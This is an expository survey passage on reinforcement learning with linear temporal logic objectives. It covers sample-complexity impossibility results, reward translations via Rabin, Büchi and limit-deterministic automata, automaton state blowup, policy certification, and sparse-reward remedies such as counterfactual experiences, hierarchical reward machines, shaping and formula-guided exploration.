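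Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing methods behave this way. They ran all fifteen combinations of five ways of turning a formula into rewards and three learning algorithms on the lever environment, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. As $p$ fell, the methods needed more and more samples to produce a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten. A gridworld with trap cells and unreliable moves gave similar results. These experiments add little to the proof, but they show that the effect already appears at quite ordinary probabilities.

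### Rewards that are correct only in the limit

The theorem is about how many samples an algorithm needs. Whether the rewards describe the task correctly is a separate problem, and researchers needed several attempts to solve it for formulas about infinite runs.

Sadigh and colleagues made an early proposal in 2014 that used a Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. As Bozkurt and colleagues describe the scheme, the agent gets a positive reward in the states it should keep revisiting and a negative reward in those it should eventually stop visiting. Hahn and colleagues showed in 2019 that the best policy under these rewards can fail the formula even when another policy would satisfy it with certainty. This can happen when the automaton has several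 pairs, or when the agent can settle into a cycle that the automaton rejects.

When there are several pairs, giving each its own reward can favour the wrong choice. Suppose the agent must end up staying for ever in either the library or the kitchen, with one pair for each. One door leads to each room 50% of the time, so the agent can always complete the task. Another leads to the library 60% of the time and to a pit 40% of the time. A reward for the library alone makes the second door look better.

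Hahn and colleagues proposed a different construction, based on a Büchi automaton. Each visit to an accepting state has probability $1 - \zeta$ of ending the run with a reward of 1. Otherwise the run continues. An agent that keeps returning to accepting states is sure to receive the reward eventually, while an agent that returns only a few times almost never receives it when $\zeta$ is close to 1.

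How close to 1 must $\zeta$ be? Suppose the formula is $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{mail}$, "keep returning to the mail room for ever", and the agent must choose between two routes. Route A starts with a badge check that shuts the agent out permanently half the time and never causes trouble afterwards. Route B has no check, but on each round trip there is a one-in-a-million chance that a door jams for good. Route A satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. Route B satisfies it with probability 0, because over infinitely many trips the door is certain to jam. With $q$ for the chance of a jam, the expected reward on route B is

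$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+\zeta q},$$

which comes to 0.9999 when $\zeta = 0.99$. The agent therefore learns to take route B. Route A comes out ahead only when $\zeta$ is above roughly 0.999999, and nobody can work out that threshold without knowing $q$.

Bozkurt and colleagues found another difficulty with such schemes, which is that Q-learning without discounting can get stuck on wrong values. If every entry in its table starts at 1, no update may ever lower it. Their own scheme with two discount factors avoids this, and there is a threshold below 1 beyond which the best policy for the rewards is also the best policy for the formula. But Yang and colleagues point out that this threshold, like the one for $\zeta$, depends on the environment's transition probabilities. More recently, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) added a counter of accepting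 states to the product MDP and gave a theoretical analysis of how to choose the parameters.

Alur and colleagues proved that no translation from LTL to discounted rewards can preserve the optimal policies in every environment without using the transition probabilities.

### Ways round the theorem

The theorem applies to such strict requirements that there are several ways to avoid it by relaxing them. The simplest is to set a deadline, which restores the full guarantee. But the designer has to pick the number of steps, and an agent that delivers the coffee one step late has failed. Deadlines are also clumsy to write in plain LTL, where "hold the cup for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms. Some specification languages, including the one by Jothimurugan and colleagues, have time limits built in.

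Discounting makes an objective learnable because it limits how much later steps can change the score. This property is called uniform continuity. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two runs that agree for the first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that every such objective is PAC-learnable, as is every objective whose value a program can compute to any desired accuracy. Here "learnable" only means that a finite bound on the number of samples exists, and the bound need not be polynomial. Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary.

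The coffee machine gives a single reward of 1, so if two runs agree for $H$ steps, their discounted returns differ by at most $\gamma^H$. For an accuracy of 0.01, a learner needs to look only 44 steps ahead when $\gamma$ is 0.9, 459 steps when it is 0.99 and about 4,600 when it is 0.999. The undiscounted formula has no such horizon, because two runs can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues used their condition to prove that both discounted reward machines and the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues, with its parameters fixed, are PAC-learnable.

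They proved the same for geometric LTL, a version of the logic that Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which every temporal operator expires after a random time. The formula $\mathsf{F}_{0.1}\,\text{desk}$, for example, gives the agent ten steps on average to reach the desk. Under all these variants, the agent no longer maximises the probability of satisfying the original formula. In the two-route office, for instance, discounting favoured the quick route past the plant. But the mail-room example suggests that the original formula isn't always what people want. Many employers would choose route B, which allows about a million deliveries before anything goes wrong, over a route that fails half the time on the first day.

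A designer can instead keep the formula and give the agent a fact about the environment, usually $p_{\min}$, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If the agent knows that any lever that works at all works at least once in a thousand pulls on average, it can calculate how long to keep trying. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a more refined quantity, the recurrence time $T$, which is the number of steps after which a run has visited every state of its final cycle twice with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Given $T$, the algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

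A polynomial sample bound can still be very large. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a gridworld whose product with the automaton had 12 states and 4 actions, with $T = 19$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Their formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair, and the result is only guaranteed to be within $6\varepsilon = 0.3$ of the optimum. The run took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, so the formula probably requires far more samples than necessary. Someone who knew only $p_{\min}$, which is 0.2 in this gridworld, would have to derive the recurrence time from a general bound, which gives about 22 billion steps instead of the true 19.

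Other work drops the fixed number of samples and requires only that the agent learn an optimal policy in the limit. Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, translate formulas into average rewards, where the score of a run is its mean reward per step over infinite time. Ordinary rewards on transitions aren't enough. For the task "visit the petrol station exactly once", a single visit has no effect on a long-run average, so a car that never stops for petrol can score as well as one that stops once. A reward machine solves this by recording the first visit and giving a reward of 1 at every later step until a second visit. Le and colleagues prove that such a machine exists for every LTL formula, and that an agent can find the optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with $\gamma$ approaching 1. However, their machines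 have to read the environment's states and actions, because Alur and colleagues had shown that machines that read only the labels can't provide such a translation in general. This makes the approach somewhat less portable between environments.

Palasamudram and colleagues reach the limit more directly by guessing $p_{\min}$. At stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below $2^{-k}$, takes as many samples as that assumption requires, and halves its tolerances. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, the guess becomes valid at stage 20. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy after some finite stage is exactly optimal. This is stronger than convergence of the values. It is also stronger than the 2025 regret-free result of Majumdar and colleagues, which, according to Palasamudram and colleagues, still permits infinitely many non-optimal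 policies. But that finite stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the agent can never detect that it has passed it.

The average-reward approach can also work without resets, which matters for a robot that nobody returns to its starting point after each attempt. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that learns in one unbroken run. It works only for formulas that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. "Never step on a plant" has to become "from some point on, never step on a plant", so that early accidents don't violate the formula. The basic version also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes pits and permanently jammed doors. The paper extends the proof to some environments where certain states can't be revisited.

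Similar assumptions make finite-time bounds possible, but rare transitions still affect them. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) measures regret, the reward an agent loses over $T$ steps by not knowing the best policy from the start. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{D\,O\,A\,T}$, where $O$ is the number of observations, $A$ the number of actions and $D$ the diameter of the product MDP, roughly the travel time between its two most distant states. If the only way into some state is a lever that works once in a million pulls, $D$ is at least about a million.

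### Checking a policy instead of learning one

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows that the same obstacle applies when a designer gives up on guarantees for the learning algorithm and tests the finished policy instead. To certify that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1, the paper uses a function that gives each state a non-negative rank, where the expected rank falls by at least some fixed amount with every step outside the target. In a finite environment, such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

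The counterexample again has three states. From the middle one, the policy reaches the target with a tiny probability and otherwise stays put. Until that transition occurs, the samples look just like those from an environment where the target is unreachable and no certificate exists. So no algorithm can produce a certificate, or check a proposed one, within a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the desired confidence.

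If the algorithm knows $p_{\min}$, it can estimate the transition probabilities, calculate the expected time to reach the target in the estimated environment, and use that time as the rank. Akshay and colleagues prove that if the estimates are close enough, the certificate also holds in the real environment. In their experiments it often held even when the estimates were too rough for the proof to apply. But the agent has to observe the route to the target, and a route of $d$ transitions may succeed with a probability as low as $p_{\min}^{\,d}$. Temporal logic is attractive partly because anyone can check a recorded run against its formula, but no number of successful runs proves that the policy will always succeed.

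### The theorem and the choice of test environments

The theorem is a weak explanation for the use of gridworlds because it already holds with three states, so moving to a small grid does not avoid the problem of rare transitions. Knowing the probabilities does. In the five-cell corridor, every move succeeds, so $p_{\min}$ is 1 and one try per action reveals everything. The designer of a simulator can choose its probabilities, whether it is a grid or a plane with zones, but nobody can give a robot in a real building a reliable lower bound. This is a real advantage of simulators, but it has little to do with their size.

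The problem that the theorem identifies also arises in reinforcement learning without temporal logic. "Reach the desk eventually" is just as hard to learn when written as an undiscounted reward of 1 at the desk. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the problem by discounting or by ending each episode after a fixed time, and a reward machine with a discount factor has the same kind of guarantee. Researchers have applied ordinary methods to video games and physical robots for years, so the theorem is unlikely to be what has kept temporal-logic methods out of complicated environments.

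Nor do the reasons that benchmark designers give for their choices, such as comparable results, depend on whether a formula is finitary.

Theory does favour small environments in a more limited sense. The bounds in the positive results depend on the number of states, so a bound that is polynomial in $|S|$ is useless for ZoneEnv, where positions are real numbers and the number of states is infinite. Methods that estimate every transition probability also have to store them, which, as Bozkurt and colleagues observe, restricts these methods to small state spaces. Someone who wants to run an algorithm with a proven guarantee and compare its policy with the true optimum will therefore choose something like the 12-state example of Perez and colleagues. This explains the gridworlds in papers about guarantees, but not those in papers that train neural networks without such guarantees.

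Every proof here takes the labelling function as given and correct, so the impossibility would remain even if a robot could recognise coffee, desks and plants without error.

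## How large the automaton grows

A deadline makes a formula learnable in theory, but the number of samples still depends on the size of the automaton. The coffee task needs only four automaton states. Other formulas of similar length need thousands, and in the worst case the automaton has more states than any computer could store.

### Ten places in order, or in any order

Suppose an agent in a gridworld has to visit ten places, $p_1$ to $p_{10}$. If the designer fixes the order, the formula is

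$$\mathsf{F}(p_1 \wedge \mathsf{F}(p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{F}\,p_{10})\dots).$$

The automaton only has to count how far along the list the agent is, from 0 to 10, so it has 11 states. If the agent may choose the order, the formula becomes

$$\mathsf{F}\,p_1 \wedge \mathsf{F}\,p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{F}\,p_{10}.$$

This formula is about as long as the other, but its automaton needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, one for every set of places the agent may have visited so far. No smaller automaton works, because for any two of these sets, some place belongs to only one of them, and an agent that then visits the other nine places completes the task in one case but not the other.

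| | Fixed order | Any order |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton states | 11 | 1,024 |
| Product states on a 100-cell grid | 1,100 | 102,400 |
| Q-learning table entries with four actions | 4,400 | 409,600 |
| Automaton states for twenty places | 21 | 1,048,576 |

An agent looking for the shortest route has to know which places it still has to visit, however the designer writes the reward, so temporal logic isn't the cause of this growth. The automaton is quite compact, since it covers all 3,628,800 possible orders with 1,024 states. A designer can reduce the number of states by imposing an order, but then the agent may have to walk further.

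The number of possible labels grows separately from the number of states. With $n$ propositions there are $2^n$ labels, so both tasks have 1,024. A full transition table has one entry for each pair of state and label, or 11,264 entries for the fixed order and 1,048,576 for any order. Translation tools usually write a condition such as "coffee and not plant" on each transition, and one condition can cover many labels. Most labels also never occur, as in LetterWorld. If the agent stands on at most one place at a time, only 11 are possible. Adding an unrelated proposition, such as "it is raining", doubles the number of possible labels but adds no states to either automaton.

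### Where the two exponentials come from

The ten-place task is exponential in the length of the formula. The worst case is doubly exponential, and a different office task shows why. Suppose a door sensor reads a badge number with $n$ binary digits, $b_1$ to $b_n$, whenever somebody enters. At the last step a guard holds up a badge, and the task succeeds if somebody entered with that badge. On finite traces the formula is

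$$\mathsf{F}\Bigl(\text{enter} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(b_i \leftrightarrow \mathsf{F}(\text{last} \wedge b_i)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where "last" is true only at the final step. Its length grows in proportion to $n$.

A nondeterministic automaton can guess which entry will match and store only that badge, so it needs roughly one state for each of the $2^n$ possible badges. A deterministic automaton has to track every badge used so far, because any of them might come up at the end. It needs a different state for each possible set of badges, and there are $2^{2^n}$ such sets. With five binary digits, there are 32 badges and about 4.3 billion sets.

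The same reasoning explains the general bounds. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) describes an automaton state by what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For a nondeterministic automaton, this is a list of subformulas that must all hold, and $n$ subformulas give at most $2^n$ lists. A deterministic automaton has to track every list that might still be satisfied, so each of its states is a set of lists, and there are at most $2^{2^n}$ such sets. The table gives the bounds for a formula of length $n$, where $O(n)$ means at most a constant times $n$. The finite-trace entries come from *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019), and the others from Esparza and colleagues.

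| Logic | Automaton | States in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf | nondeterministic finite | $2^{O(n)}$ |
| LTLf | deterministic finite | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |
| LTL | nondeterministic Büchi | $2^{O(n)}$ |
| LTL | limit-deterministic Büchi | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |
| LTL | deterministic Rabin | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |

The limit-deterministic automata that Bozkurt and colleagues use for endless tasks still allow some guessing, but this doesn't eliminate exponential growth. In the construction of Esparza and colleagues, each jump guesses which subformulas will keep coming true and which will eventually stay true. Each state can have up to $2^n$ such guesses, and each guess becomes an extra action in the product MDP.

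Better translation algorithms can't get below the doubly exponential bound in general. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) cites a family of LTL formulas, with length proportional to $n$, whose smallest deterministic automata of one standard type have doubly exponentially many states. Imposing deadlines doesn't avoid the bound either. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that one of the classic lower-bound proofs uses a property that is always settled as true or false after finitely many steps. Such formulas are finitary, and therefore PAC-learnable by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, but their automata can still be doubly exponentially large.

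Finite traces make the translation easier. The traditional route for LTL, described in *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012), first builds a nondeterministic automaton with up to about $m = 2^n$ states, then makes it deterministic, which can require $m^{O(m)}$ states. On finite traces, the second step only has to track which of the $m$ states the automaton could be in, so $2^m$ states are enough. Every deterministic finite automaton also has a unique smallest equivalent, which programs can compute efficiently.

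*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) extends these advantages to endless tasks. It translates LTL into LTLf+, a logic in which each finite-trace formula must hold on some, all, infinitely many, or all but finitely many prefixes of the run. Most of the work then takes place on finite automata. But the formula must first be put into a normal form that can be exponentially longer, and the total number of states is still doubly exponential. The longer formula doesn't add a third exponential, because combining $2^n$ automata with $2^{2^n}$ states each gives $(2^{2^n})^{2^n} = 2^{2^{2n}}$ states, which only changes the inner exponent.

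### Sizes in practice

The formulas in reinforcement learning papers tend to have small automata. In Olivieri and colleagues' main example, a parking task, the agent must reach point A and then point B while staying out of an unsafe area. This task has the same structure as the coffee formula, so four states are enough. One round of the office patrol, visiting A, B, C and D in order without breaking a decoration, needs six. The crafting task of collecting iron and wood in either order and then using the factory needs five, only one more than with a fixed order.

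Larger tests come from reactive synthesis, which computes controllers directly from formulas. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) cites evidence that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice for finite traces. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning* reports that in earlier work by Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi, the smallest deterministic automata tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic ones that translation tools produced, although deterministic automata can in theory be exponentially larger. The tools' nondeterministic automata contained a lot of redundancy, and minimising the deterministic ones removed it.

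*LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) also found that minimised deterministic automata often avoided the theoretical gap. But automata that account for every possible value of the propositions the controller can't observe grew much faster, and their construction failed beyond size 8 in one family of benchmark problems and beyond size 6 in another. Hidden propositions are common outside simulators, so this faster growth matters more for robots than for gridworlds.

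Large automata can also slow down training. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, trained networks to recognise images in a sequence when the only feedback was whether the whole sequence satisfied a formula. They compared two methods that use automata, FuzzyA and NeSyA, with their own method, which evaluates the formula directly. Their formulas joined one to four common patterns, such as "B cannot occur before A". With handwritten digits and one of their two sets of patterns, the logic part of each pass through the training data took the following times, in seconds:

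| Patterns joined | Direct evaluation | FuzzyA | NeSyA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 4.86 | 10.38 |

With four patterns, all three methods recognised 92.7% of the images, so the extra time did not improve accuracy. The times exclude building the automaton, but they probably still overstate the problem for reinforcement learning. The labels in this experiment are uncertain, so the program has to update a value for every automaton state at every step. With exact labels it follows a single transition, which takes about the same time whether the automaton has 11 states or 1,024. Direct evaluation isn't a ready-made replacement for the automaton, because it works backwards from the end of a finished sequence, and an agent has to act before the end.

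These results suggest that doubly exponential growth is rare, since few tasks require comparing the present with everything that came before, as the badge task does. Ordinary exponential growth is easier to run into, because a list of errands that the agent may do in any order is enough to cause it.

### Rewriting the formula as events occur

An agent can avoid building the whole automaton in advance by using progression, which rewrites the formula after each label into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Esparza and colleagues call the result the formula "after" the label. A proposition becomes true or false depending on the label, and $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ becomes $\varphi$. The rules for "eventually" and "always" are

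$$\text{after}(\mathsf{F}\,\varphi) = \text{after}(\varphi) \vee \mathsf{F}\,\varphi, \qquad \text{after}(\mathsf{G}\,\varphi) = \text{after}(\varphi) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\varphi.$$

For $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$, either the current step starts a successful continuation or the agent can try again later. For $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, the current step must be acceptable and so must all later ones. The coffee formula develops like this:

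| Label | What remains | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | $\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{desk}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant}$ | $q_0$ |
| {coffee} | $\bigl(\mathsf{F}\,\text{desk} \vee \mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{desk})\bigr) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant}$ | $q_1$ |
| {desk} | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant}$ | $q_2$ |
| {plant} | false | $q_3$ |

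These are the same four states as before. If the episode stops early, an "eventually" condition that has not yet been met counts as false, and an "always" condition that has not been violated counts as true.

Building the automaton on the fly means storing each remaining formula as a new state when it first occurs. In the any-order task, an agent that enters one place at a time passes through only 11 of the 1,024 states in a successful episode. But the worst-case bound doesn't change, and an agent that explores enough will eventually reach most of the states.

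The program also has to check whether it has already stored an equivalent formula, which takes time. A quick check can miss duplicates. In the row for $q_1$, the part in brackets is equivalent to $\mathsf{F}\,\text{desk}$ alone, but a check that treats each "eventually" formula as an unanalysed unit won't detect this. Minimising the finished automaton would merge such duplicates, but the program would have to build the whole automaton first.

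On-the-fly construction is also hard to combine with counterfactual updates, which need a list of all the automaton states. For each real experience, Olivieri and colleagues create $|Q|$ artificial ones, where $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states, and their full method creates $2|Q|$. That would be 2,048 with the any-order automaton.

### Building in parts and building in advance

A designer can also translate the parts of a formula separately. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) notes that translation can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, but combining two finished automata takes only polynomial time in their sizes. Ten separate automata for "eventually $p_i$" have two states each, or 20 in total. Combining them one at a time still produces 1,024 states, because each added automaton doubles the number. The program can avoid this by keeping the ten automata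 separate and running them side by side.

The drawback is that separate automata may keep distinctions that don't matter. For example, the first half of $\mathsf{F}\,\text{desk} \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{desk})$ is redundant. Separate automata for the two halves can reach five combinations of states, while a single automaton for the whole formula needs only three states.

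When an agent trains on many formulas, the designer can translate them all beforehand, as Pannacci and colleagues did with 10,000 formulas. The training program then only looks up transitions. This doesn't reduce the total translation work, and the automata take up memory. Full transition tables for 10,000 ten-place tasks would take about 113 million entries if the order of the places is fixed, and 10.5 billion if it isn't. A formula that first appears after training still has to be translated.

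### Hierarchies, stacks and first-order conditions

In a hierarchy of reward machines, one machine can call another and wait for it to finish. Suppose the lowest machine describes one coffee delivery in three states, and each of nine machines above it calls the one below twice. The top machine then describes 512 deliveries, or 1,024 events. A flat machine would need 1,025 states to describe them, whereas the hierarchy needs 30, three in each of its ten machines.

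But the agent's position in the task is still its position in all ten machines, so the full product MDP is no smaller. The agent saves effort by learning one delivery policy and using it 512 times. Its routes may be longer as a result, because a policy for one delivery ignores what comes next. The hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues lost some reward in the office for a similar reason. A hierarchy helps less when errands can be done in any order, because the top machine still has to record which ones the agent has finished.

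A pushdown reward machine adds a stack, a memory where the machine can add or remove items only at the top. For example, an agent might have to collect cups from around an office and later wash exactly as many as it collected. If the number of cups has no upper limit, no finite automaton can keep this count. A pushdown machine can, by adding an item for each cup collected and removing one for each cup washed. The product MDP then includes the contents of the stack, so it can have infinitely many states. If the agent sees only the top item, its table stays finite, but it can't tell three remaining cups from thirty.

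First-order reward machines allow conditions about objects and quantities, such as "some box is within one metre". With ten boxes, an ordinary vocabulary would need ten propositions to express this, which gives 1,024 possible labels. Olivieri and colleagues replace the condition with a single letter and translate the resulting formula in the usual way. This replaces the work of writing labelling code with that of running a solver to check the condition at every training step.

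The worst-case bound on the automaton stays the same. Their language allows "some" and "every" only inside a condition about the current moment, so a designer can't shorten the any-order task to "for every place, eventually visit it". The formula still needs ten separate parts, and its automaton still needs 1,024 states. They also had to leave out conditions that compare a quantity with its value at the next step, because the full logic is undecidable, meaning no program can answer every question about its formulas.

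### Tables and neural networks

An agent that learns with a table has more entries to learn as the automaton grows. In the any-order task, it needs separate experience for each of the 409,600 entries, because updating one doesn't change the others.

A neural network can apply what it learns in one automaton state to others. It can receive ten extra inputs that show which places the agent has visited, instead of a single state number between 1 and 1,024. It might then learn once how to walk to the kitchen and use this whether or not the agent has already been to the library. The number of automaton states is therefore a poor guide to how large the network must be or how much training it needs. The network may still choose badly after a combination of visits that it has rarely seen, so only experiments can show how well it performs.

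The bounds still apply to any step that processes the automaton state by state, such as building it in full, minimising it or making counterfactual updates. They can explain why a designer would prefer short formulas with few independent goals, but they are a poor explanation for the use of gridworlds, because the automaton depends only on the formula. The any-order task has 1,024 automaton states on a grid, on a plane with coloured zones and in a real office, and a designer who moves the task between these settings doesn't have to translate the formula again.

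## Simulator experiments on sparse reward

The automaton stays the same size when a designer moves a task from a small grid to a large building, but the agent takes much longer to find its first reward. Suppose a formula requires five subgoals in order, and an agent moving at random has a 10% chance of reaching each one after completing those before it. It completes the whole sequence with probability $0.1^5$, or once in 100,000 attempts on average. At 100 steps per attempt, one success takes an average of ten million steps.

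If the reward depends only on whether the run satisfied the formula, every failed attempt gets 0. Of the 100,000 attempts, about 10,000 reach the first subgoal, 1,000 the second, 100 the third and 10 the fourth. Nine of those last ten fall one subgoal short, and they get the same reward as a run in which the agent never left its starting cell. If the agent's estimates start at zero, they stay there until the first success, and the agent keeps acting at random until then.

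The experiments on sparse reward run in simulators with exact labels, so wrong labels can't have caused the failures.

### One move, many lessons

An agent in the corridor that walks from cell 4 to the desk without coffee gets no reward. But the training program has the whole reward machine, so it can compute that the same move in $q_1$ would have led to $q_2$ and earned a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every real move, the program computes the next automaton state and the reward from each possible current state, and passes all these experiences to the learning algorithm.

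The agent can therefore learn the way to the desk before it has found the coffee machine. The artificial experiences are as reliable as the real one, because the agent's movement doesn't depend on the automaton state. Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy.

The baseline in the experiments was Q-learning on the product MDP. In both gridworlds, every method started with estimates of 2, well above any return the agent could get, which encourages it to try new actions. In the office world, with the agent switching between four tasks, CRM soon found optimal policies and far outperformed the baseline. The gap was smaller when the agent was trained on the hardest office task alone. It was much larger in the crafting world, where rewards are rarer, and Toro Icarte and colleagues call plain Q-learning "hopeless" there.

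Another experiment tested the limits of CRM on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. In one task, the robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two marks, with 1,000 steps per episode. CRM averaged 9 laps by the end of training. The baseline, DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, was no better than random even after 30 million steps, which took over three days of computing.

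In the other task, the robot had to pass five marks in order and got its reward at the last one. CRM reached the last mark in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. It gives a move an artificial reward only if that move would have completed the task from some other automaton state. Here the only such move is arriving at the last mark, so a robot that never gets there receives no artificial reward.

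### A separate policy for each stage

Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method does better on that task. It trains one policy for each transition between automaton states, such as from "no coffee" to "coffee", and gives it a bonus when the transition happens. A higher-level policy chooses which transition to attempt next. The robot so gets a reward at every mark, and it reached the last one in fewer than 90 steps.

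In the example with five subgoals, the first policy gets its first bonus after about ten attempts. Once that policy is reliable, the agent has usually completed the first subgoal before it tries the second, so the probabilities no longer multiply. If the agent needed 100 attempts to learn each stage, it would need 500 in all.

The drawback is that each policy is myopic, pursuing its own subgoal without regard to later ones. In the office, the coffee policy goes to the nearest machine even when using another would make the whole trip to the desk shorter. In the lap task, the hierarchical agent ran at full speed until it reached a mark, overshot, and then turned round, whereas the CRM agent learned to slow down before the mark. The hierarchical agent completed about 6 laps.

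### Rewards for progress through the automaton

Another approach keeps a single policy and adds intermediate rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$ to the reward for each move.

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a tiny environment in which the agent can choose any label it likes, and compute the best return from each automaton state. For the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, this return is 0.9 in $q_0$ and 1 in $q_1$. The potentials are the negatives of these values, and final states get 0. The extra rewards in the corridor are then as follows:

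| Event | Automaton state | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary move without coffee | $q_0 \to q_0$ | 0.09 |
| reaching the coffee machine | $q_0 \to q_1$ | 0 |
| ordinary move with coffee | $q_1 \to q_1$ | 0.10 |
| delivering the coffee | $q_1 \to q_2$ | 1 |
| stepping on the plant without coffee | $q_0 \to q_3$ | 0.9 |
| stepping on the plant with coffee | $q_1 \to q_3$ | 1 |

The extra rewards in any run, discounted to the start, add up to exactly 0.9, whether the agent wanders forever or delivers the coffee. Only the original reward separates these runs, so giving 0.9 for stepping on the plant seems perverse but doesn't change the optimal policy. The extra rewards can affect only the speed of learning.

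The first row shows the main limit of automaton-based shaping. Until the agent reaches the coffee machine or the plant, every move earns 0.09, whether it leads towards the coffee or away from it. Any shaping that depends only on the automaton state can reward the agent for reaching the coffee machine but can't help the agent find it, because that state changes only when some proposition becomes true.

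Shaping improved Q-learning and CRM in the two gridworlds but made the hierarchical method worse, and Toro Icarte and colleagues aren't certain why. When agents learned several tasks in the water world, shaping made every method worse. Ground-Compose-Reinforce, a later method that learns its labels from data, adds separate shaping for propositions that are rarely true.

In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) propose a more detailed record of progress than the automaton state. Their program marks each part of the formula as true, false or still open at every step. For the task "eventually get key A and eventually get key B", it tracks five parts: the two keys, the two "eventually" statements and the whole formula. When the agent picks up key A, "eventually key A" becomes true, while "eventually key B" and the whole formula stay open. The program then shortens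 the record by merging repeated values.

If two runs have different records, the agent approached the task differently in each, so the records could help it look for new solutions instead of repeating old ones. Brindise and colleagues present this idea as theory and leave extensive experiments to later work. Their record also depends entirely on labels, so it can't guide an agent that hasn't found its first key.

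### Goals that recur

Discounting adds another difficulty in tasks that never end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. An agent that has to keep returning to a distant mail room therefore gains little from the trip, even if it has learned the route.

Eventual discounting, which Voloshin, Verma and Yue proposed in 2023, applies the discount factor only when the run visits an accepting state. With a reward of 1 per visit, the first visit counts as 1, the second as $\gamma$ and the third as $\gamma^2$, however many steps lie between them. This is equivalent to the 2019 scheme with two discount factors when the factor for ordinary steps is 1. The drawback is that the agent is not rewarded for speed, since a round trip of ten steps earns the same as one of a thousand.

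Voloshin and colleagues combine this objective with a replay method similar to CRM, which reuses stored moves with other automaton states. The replay makes rewards more frequent. Eventual discounting alone only preserves the value of rewards the agent has found, so an agent that has never reached an accepting state learns nothing from it.

### Exploration guided by the formula

A designer can also leave the rewards alone and change how the agent explores. In the usual approach, the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) replaces some of the random actions with ones that should bring the agent closer to satisfying the formula.

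To choose such an action, the program first finds the automaton states that are one transition closer to acceptance, then the places in the environment whose labels would cause that transition. As the agent moves around, the program also maps which places lead to which others and how reliably. It uses this map to find the shortest route to a place with one of those labels, and the agent takes the action most likely to start it along that route.

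Kantaros and Wang describe a robot that must leave a building by either of two exits, each three moves away. The best actions along the first route succeed with probabilities 0.51, 0.9 and 1, and those along the second with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The product is higher for the first route (0.459 against 0.324), so the robot starts along it. Because the program considers only the shortest routes, it can send the robot through two risky moves instead of four safe ones. This affects only exploration, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero over time, so the final policy can still be the safe one.

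In simulations, this method needed fewer samples than random exploration and two standard alternatives, one of which favours rarely tried actions. The advantage grew with the size of the product MDP. But the agent needs a record of which places carry which labels and a map that connects them. Early in training it may have neither, so it picks its target places at random, and if it can't find a route, it picks the action at random too. The guidance therefore becomes useful only after the agent has explored enough to fill in part of the map. The method also requires a finite number of places, which suits a gridworld or a building divided into regions.

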